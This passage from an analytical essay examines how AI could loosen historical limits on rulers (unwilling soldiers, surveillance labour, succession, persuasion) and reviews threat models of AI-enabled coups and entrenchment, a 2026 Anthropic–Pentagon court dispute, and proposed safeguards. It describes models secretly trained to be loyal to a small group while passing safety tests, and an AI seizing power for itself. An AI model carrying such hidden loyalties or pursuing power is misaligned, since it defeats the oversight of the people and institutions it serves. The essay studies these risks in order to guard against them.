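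Some of the work depended on people outside the security forces. Officials told doctors to issue death certificates without a post-mortem, and hospitals recorded gunshot wounds under other diagnoses. Security forces beat medical staff who would not help them arrest patients, and by mid-February they had detained more than 100 health workers. Software could falsify the records but not treat the wounded. A government with a drone army would also still be vulnerable to strikes until machines could do the strikers' jobs.

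A ruler would not have to replace everyone with machines, though. Suppose he has 100,000 soldiers and only 5,000 would fire on any crowd he chose. If drones let each of those 5,000 do the work of 20, he no longer needs the other 95,000. The drones would not have to be fully autonomous, so soldiers' reluctance to fire could stop protecting people well before AI could run an army alone.

### Machines that refuse or fail

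AI systems might also refuse orders, if their makers design them to. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons should be accountable to courts, legislatures and senior human overseers. A court or legal panel could control an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to look for lawful authority and respond to it. He also wants to ban the use of these weapons inside the United States.

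These rules could restrain an elected government that still obeys its courts, but they would do little against a ruler who appoints the judges or trains the weapons himself. Retraining can already remove some political restrictions from a published chatbot, so an army with its own engineers could presumably change a weapon's instructions too.

Failure is harder to rule out. A weapon that chose its targets using data distorted by local officials could kill the ruler's own supporters. Opponents might jam its signals or break into its software. Machines that share software can also fail together. If each of 1,000 soldiers has a 5 percent chance of refusing an order, independently of the others, about 950 will obey. If 1,000 drones share software that has a 5 percent chance of being disabled, the ruler will usually have all of them but occasionally have none. Soldiers influence one another, so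 a mutiny can also spread quickly, but a regiment rarely stops working in an instant, as a hacked fleet of drones could.

### The operators as insiders

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines will depend on the people who command, maintain and update them. On Svolik's figures, he would be reducing the danger from popular uprisings, which have removed few dictators, but increasing the danger from insiders, who have removed many. An engineer with control of the drones might need only a password to seize the capital, whereas a colonel has to persuade his officers and men to follow him.

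The ruler could respond by dividing control among several people, so that no one could use the weapons alone. This would make a sudden coup harder, but it would also give each of them a chance to block his orders. Or he could keep the controls himself and become an autocrat whom no ally can threaten. That would be difficult if he didn't understand the system, since he would have to trust whoever told him he was in control.

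A coup by the operators would not necessarily free anyone else, and the next ruler would inherit the same drones. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 45 percent of successful revolts between 1946 and 2012 but only 10 percent of successful coups.

### Watching the enforcers

AI could strengthen a ruler by helping him find disloyal soldiers, even before it replaced any of them. Officers are much easier to monitor than the public, because the government knows their names, controls their postings and issues many of their phones and computers.

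False positives are also less of a problem for a ruler when he screens officers than when he screens the public. Suppose that ten of 10,000 officers are plotting, and that a system is 99 percent accurate at identifying both plotters and loyal officers. It would flag the ten plotters and about 100 innocent colleagues, so roughly one flag in 11 would be correct, compared with one in 1,000 when the same system screens a million citizens for ten threats. The ruler could move all 110 officers to posts where they command no troops, without putting anyone on trial.

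A ruler could use loyalty scores to decide promotions even when there is no plot to uncover. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that security forces may be less willing to attack protesters when promotion depends on performance instead of politics. Scoring officers for loyalty would encourage them to attack, since anyone who wanted a promotion would have to avoid looking reluctant.

Monitoring could also shift power from a ruler's allies to the ruler. In Svolik's account, allies can restrain a ruler only by threatening to remove him, and that threat is not credible if he learns of every conspiracy at its first meeting. Monitoring might therefore make personal rule like Stalin's more common.

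Monitoring would be less useful against an unplanned refusal to obey orders. The Romanian army changed sides within days, and many of its soldiers probably did not know beforehand what they would do. A ruler who could follow his units' messages during a crisis might see which ones were hesitating and replace them, but only if he still had other units to send.

The ruler would also have to trust whoever ran the monitoring. That person would have a list of the officers most likely to join a coup, and could warn him about them or recruit them.

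## What this implies for theories of AI-enabled seizure and entrenchment of power

Much of the writing on AI and concentrated power consists of threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could happen, who would cause it and what they would need. Four of them depend heavily on the limits that held back earlier rulers. A small group might use AI to stage a coup, or an existing autocracy might use it to become almost impossible to remove. Someone might gain power by persuading the public, or citizens might slowly lose influence because rulers no longer need their work.

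### A coup by a small group

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a handful of people, or even one person, could use sufficiently advanced AI to take over an established democracy. Their account has roughly these steps:

1. A few people control very capable AI because they run an AI company, a government or an army.
2. They make the AI loyal to themselves. A head of state might simply order this, while a company's leaders might do it secretly in training, so that the AI passes its safety tests and still obeys them later.
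3. They keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack, design weapons and win people over. (Partly persuasion and surveillance.)
4. AI takes over so much military and government work that soldiers and officials can no longer stop a coup by refusing to help. (Enforcers.)
5. The group seizes power and uses the same systems to keep it. (Enforcers and surveillance.)

The history of coups supports the idea behind step 4, that plotters are in danger because they need so many helpers. If each person who knows about a plot has a 1 percent chance of giving it away, a plot involving 100 people has about a 37 percent chance of staying secret, while one involving five has about a 95 percent chance. AI that let five people do the work of 100 would make a coup much safer to attempt.

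This would matter more in a democracy than in a country like Iran, because an elected president who ordered the army to close the legislature would probably find few soldiers willing to help. But the figures on how insiders remove rulers come from dictatorships, so they do not show how often a coup would succeed in a country with working courts and a free press.

Persuasion is less important to the plot, since the plotters need to win over very few people, but it could matter more in the hours afterwards. People in Leipzig marched partly because they expected others to march, so a group that controlled the main chatbots and broadcasters could discourage resistance by telling everyone that it had already failed.

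The plotters would also have to trust the AI. In a reply to Davidson and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that plotters could not easily use people to check on the AI while it was seizing power for them. If its real aims differed from theirs, it could take power for itself. A dictator faces a milder version of this risk with his security chief. The risk might deter cautious plotters, but overconfident ones would go ahead and endanger everybody else too.

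The LessWrong essay *Here Are The Pathways* argues that almost any future authoritarian or totalitarian regime would use the most advanced AI available to seize control. That is probably true, but the AI wouldn't necessarily be decisive. For now, a group attempting a coup would still need people for most of the physical work, and those people could refuse.

### Entrenchment of an existing autocracy

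An autocracy that already has police and soldiers doesn't need to seize power. To entrench its power, so that it becomes very hard to remove, perhaps for generations, it must stop opponents from organising, which depends mostly on surveillance, and keep its enforcers obedient. It must also pass power to successors who want to preserve the system, and avoid falling so far behind other countries that they could remove it.

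The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the hardest of these problems. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he observes that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death. Control loosened when new leaders were unwilling to keep inflicting such suffering. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of hand. Many senior officials had seen that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system.

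Caplan thinks better surveillance of the public would make dissent easier to root out but would not make totalitarian rule last longer. In his view, the main danger to such a regime comes from sceptics inside the party who hide their views until they reach the top.

The end of East Germany fits this argument well, since the Stasi's informers could not make up for a change of leader in Moscow. But Caplan was thinking of cameras pointed at ordinary citizens. Rulers could also use AI to read decades of an official's messages before promoting him, and they can screen a few hundred candidates much more effectively than a whole population.

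An invented example shows how much this could help. If each new leader has a chance q of being a secret reformer, the chance that a regime gets n hard-liners in a row is

**(1 − q)^n**

Suppose that one in five candidates for the top job is a secret reformer and the party cannot tell which. The chance of five hard-liners in a row is about 33 percent. Now suppose that AI screening removes three quarters of the reformers and none of the hard-liners. Reformers then make up about 6 percent of the remaining candidates, and the chance of five hard-liners in a row rises to about 74 percent. Even with this screening, the chance of ten hard-liners in a row is about 55 percent.

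Real screening would probably work less well. An ambitious reformer who knows that software reads his messages will write nothing incriminating, and some leaders may decide to reform only after they take office. So AI could plausibly help an autocracy survive for several more decades, but screening alone is unlikely to preserve one for many centuries.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how a regime could avoid succession. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental work people can do. They argue that an institution run by AGI could store exact copies of its goals, check them for errors and pursue them for millions of years, as long as no outside power could stop it. No past ruler could copy his goals exactly into a successor, so history offers almost no evidence about whether this would work. But history does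 suggest that succession is one of the main reasons harsh regimes have softened, and that reason would disappear if this did work.

Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within 1,000 years and lasting at least another 1,000. His other estimates are more informative because they show how much his argument depends on the number of independent countries. His figure would drop to 0.1 percent if that number did not fall, and rise to 25 percent if only one country remained. Without a freer country to compare theirs with, officials would have less reason to lose faith in their system.

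In a footnote, Caplan discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a breakthrough in AI could let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan finds it highly implausible that the leading country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. His estimate depends heavily on that judgement, but a short head start might be enough if the AI itself sped up further research and so widened the lead.

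### Power through mass persuasion

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Persuasion Tools* (2020) considers how AI that can't plan or act for itself could shift power. In one version, a political movement or company acquires more persuasive AI than its rivals, gets many people to listen to it and changes what they believe. Those people then vote for the group or obey it. These steps all depend on persuasion, but a group that wanted to stay in power after losing popularity would also need surveillance and enforcers.

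Research on broadcasting offers little support for theories of a quick takeover through propaganda. Propaganda's effects on votes were mostly small, and rulers usually needed power before they could control broadcasting, as the Nazis did with German radio.

Small effects can still decide an election. If 2 percent of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 4 percentage points. But in a competitive election the other side can use AI too, and the winner still faces courts, a legislature and another election. Persuasion would be more dangerous as part of a plan to win narrowly and then weaken those institutions.

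A more worrying version involves AI that people talk to every day, as an assistant, tutor or companion. Friends and partners probably influence people more than advertisements do, and until now no propagandist could give each citizen that much personal attention. Such an AI's effect on people's opinions could be temporary, as long as it brought them back before the effect wore off.

The persuasion experiments give a rough idea of how the effects of repeated conversations might add up. If monthly conversations each moved someone by 10 points, and 40 percent of any shift survived until the next one, the total after each conversation would level off at about 17 points (10 + 4 + 1.6 and so on). More frequent conversations would leave less time for the effect to fade, though each would probably add less. Nobody has measured the effect of years of such conversations.

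People might also choose an AI that agrees with them. Russian state television seems to have kept Putin's supporters loyal mainly by affirming what they already believed. Millions of personal assistants doing the same could make supporters of a government, or of an extreme movement, very hard for opponents to persuade. This would help a group keep followers more than win new ones.

### Rulers who no longer need their citizens

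*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose political power without anyone planning a takeover. In this scenario, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages. Strikes then put little pressure on either. AI also replaces officials and soldiers, who might have refused orders. People may still vote and protest, but rulers have less reason to listen. Surveillance and persuasion become important only near the end, if citizens try to reverse the process.

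Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. Bullock and colleagues (2025) argue that such AI could push free societies toward state surveillance and control, or cause their governments to lose legitimacy to companies and other groups that use AI better.

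Some evidence suggests that people's work gives them leverage over governments. Poland's main opposition movement was a trade union, and doctors in Iran could refuse to help the police find wounded protesters. Welfare spending grew more slowly in Chinese counties with better police databases, a small sign that governments may spend less on people's welfare when they can control them more cheaply.

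But people have other sources of leverage besides their work. Pensioners in democracies do little paid work, and governments still court them because they vote. Gradual disempowerment would therefore require elections and courts to weaken as well. Kulveit and colleagues think they would, because AI companies and their owners could use their wealth to influence politics. No government has ever been able to do without its people's labour, so past autocracies cannot show how far this would go. The process would at least be slow enough for voters to notice and object while their votes still counted.

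### What happens to each limit

The table gives the likely effect of AI on eight limits that held back past rulers. "Worsens" means AI makes the limit a bigger obstacle for the ruler.

| Limit | Effect of AI | Main reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of official sources | Weakens | Chatbots can repeat state media without naming it, though users may learn to distrust them too | Moderate |
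| Scarce attention | Keeps for most propaganda, weakens for chatbots people already use | People still ignore political messages they have to seek out | Moderate for propaganda, weak for chatbots |
| Labour | Removes for reading and writing, keeps for most physical work | Software can process far more text than informers and censors could | Strong |
| False positives | Weakens | Better systems make fewer errors, but different checks often share the same ones | Strong on the arithmetic, weak on actual error rates |
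| Evasion | Weakens | Avoiding phones and cameras takes constant effort | Weak |
| Bad data | Keeps | Frightened citizens and self-interested officials still distort what the software learns from | Moderate |
| Unwilling enforcers | Weakens now, could remove later | Rulers can screen officers for loyalty, but machines cannot yet replace most of them | Weak |
| Rival insiders | Weakens for officers whom the ruler monitors, worsens for those who run the AI | A few operators could control both the files and the weapons | Weak |

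The evidence is strongest for desk work and weakest for enforcers and insiders, who have mattered most to whether rulers fell. Confident claims about how AI would affect coups are therefore based mostly on theory.

False positives and bad data may restrain governments less than the table suggests, because some governments act on unreliable systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in different countries. In Xinjiang, a Chinese police platform gathers biometric, medical, location and other data on Uyghurs, but reportedly uses simple rules to decide whom to detain. Israel's military used a system called Lavender, which had an error margin of 10 percent, to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The military says analysts check each target against international law, but investigative reports found that they spent about 20 seconds on each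 and checked only that the person was male. In both places, the errors mostly harmed the people wrongly identified.

### Democracies and companies

Most research on propaganda and surveillance is about governments that already controlled the police, courts and main broadcasters. In a democracy, rivals can answer propaganda, journalists can expose a secret database and judges can order the government to stop using it. An estimate of what extra surveillance did in a Chinese county is therefore weak evidence of what the same cameras would do in Britain.

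Someone who seized power in a democracy would have one advantage over established autocrats. People who have never feared their government have spent years writing openly about politics under their own names, so the new ruler would inherit honest records of what millions of people thought, which the Stasi never had. The shortage of examples that makes it hard to train censorship software in China would be a smaller problem at first.

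Sania and colleagues find many of the same risky features in democracies and autocracies, including connected databases and weak checks on users. American police can use a network of licence-plate cameras covering over 6,000 cities. They must record why they search it, but their reasons are often too vague to audit. Moscow's metro introduced facial recognition as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 people over protests, and they arrested some past protesters before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

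This does not show that democracies run the same risk, because the researchers looked for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later work. They also found that only one of the six systems had been formally dismantled, a welfare-fraud program that Amsterdam officials dropped after audits found bias. An elected city government could admit that mistake, but it is harder to imagine the authorities in Xinjiang doing so.

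The evidence applies even less directly to companies. A company has no prisons, its staff can resign and its customers can usually go elsewhere. Courts can also enforce agreements between its directors, but not a bargain between a dictator and his generals. But engineers are a company's nearest equivalent to enforcers, since its leaders would need some of them to build a secret loyalty into a model. If AI did more of that work, fewer people could refuse or warn anyone.

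### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the American military went to court after disagreeing about who should decide how the military uses AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before.

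Hegseth then declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Emails that a court later released show that the two sides had been arguing over limits on the model's use, not access to it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*).

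The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should control military operations. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The government also says it acted lawfully and for national security reasons.

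Anthropic says its two restrictions should stay however else the military uses Claude, and that the government illegally retaliated against it. In August a federal judge ruled in its favour over one designation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under another law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk.

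In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

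Each side is worried about a real way power could become concentrated. A company that can change how the army's AI behaves could use that AI for its own ends, which is how a secret loyalty would work. A government that can use AI for anything lawful may be able to do things lawmakers never considered, because they wrote the surveillance laws when people had to read what was collected.

One company's refusal is a weak safeguard. The military can buy from the company's competitors, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of the military's close ties with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. In March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that they "don't get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations were good or bad, according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt. Anthropic's rule also protects only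 Americans from mass surveillance, and a company can later drop a limit it has set in a contract.

### Safeguards

Surveillance and control of enforcers seem more useful for holding power than persuasive messages do, so laws about them should probably come first. Limits on domestic surveillance work best if they restrict what a government collects, which databases it connects and how long it keeps the data. A later ruler who repeals the rules on how officials may use files still can't read the ones already deleted. The Moscow metro and China's health codes show how quickly officials can find a new use for a system. Sania and colleagues advise developers to expect this and build protections into the software, because users often ignore procedures.

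*Checks on who commands AI systems* should prevent any one person, in a government or a company, from changing whom a military or police system obeys. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Courts and legislators could also receive records of officials' orders to these systems. These measures would address both the government's concern about suppliers in the Anthropic dispute and the company's concern about the government.

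Requiring a person to approve each strike or arrest protects people less than it seems to. Deccan Chronicle's commentary *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) says that keeping a human in the "kill chain" only partly addresses the danger. Someone with 20 seconds to check a name exercises little judgement. Soldiers in Romania could hold their fire because they saw the crowd, understood the order and could refuse together. An operator would need enough time and information to do the same, and protection from punishment afterwards.

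Several independent sources of AI answers would make it harder for a government or company to decide what everyone learns. Separate ownership would not be enough, since models from different companies can repeat the same state media if they train on the same text. People would also have to use these sources, and the Beijing students neglected foreign news even when it was free, which suggests that many might not. Schools and public services could help by using more than one supplier.

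Some safeguards could concentrate power. A world authority strong enough to stop every dangerous use of AI would also attract anyone who wanted to rule the world. Caplan warns that fear of other catastrophes could lead countries to unite under a government that later became totalitarian. He would rather leave individuals free to use new technology, scrutinise governments' use of it heavily and keep many independent countries. Keeping many countries would preserve places that people could flee to and compare with their own, but it would make it harder to stop a single government from building an army of machines.
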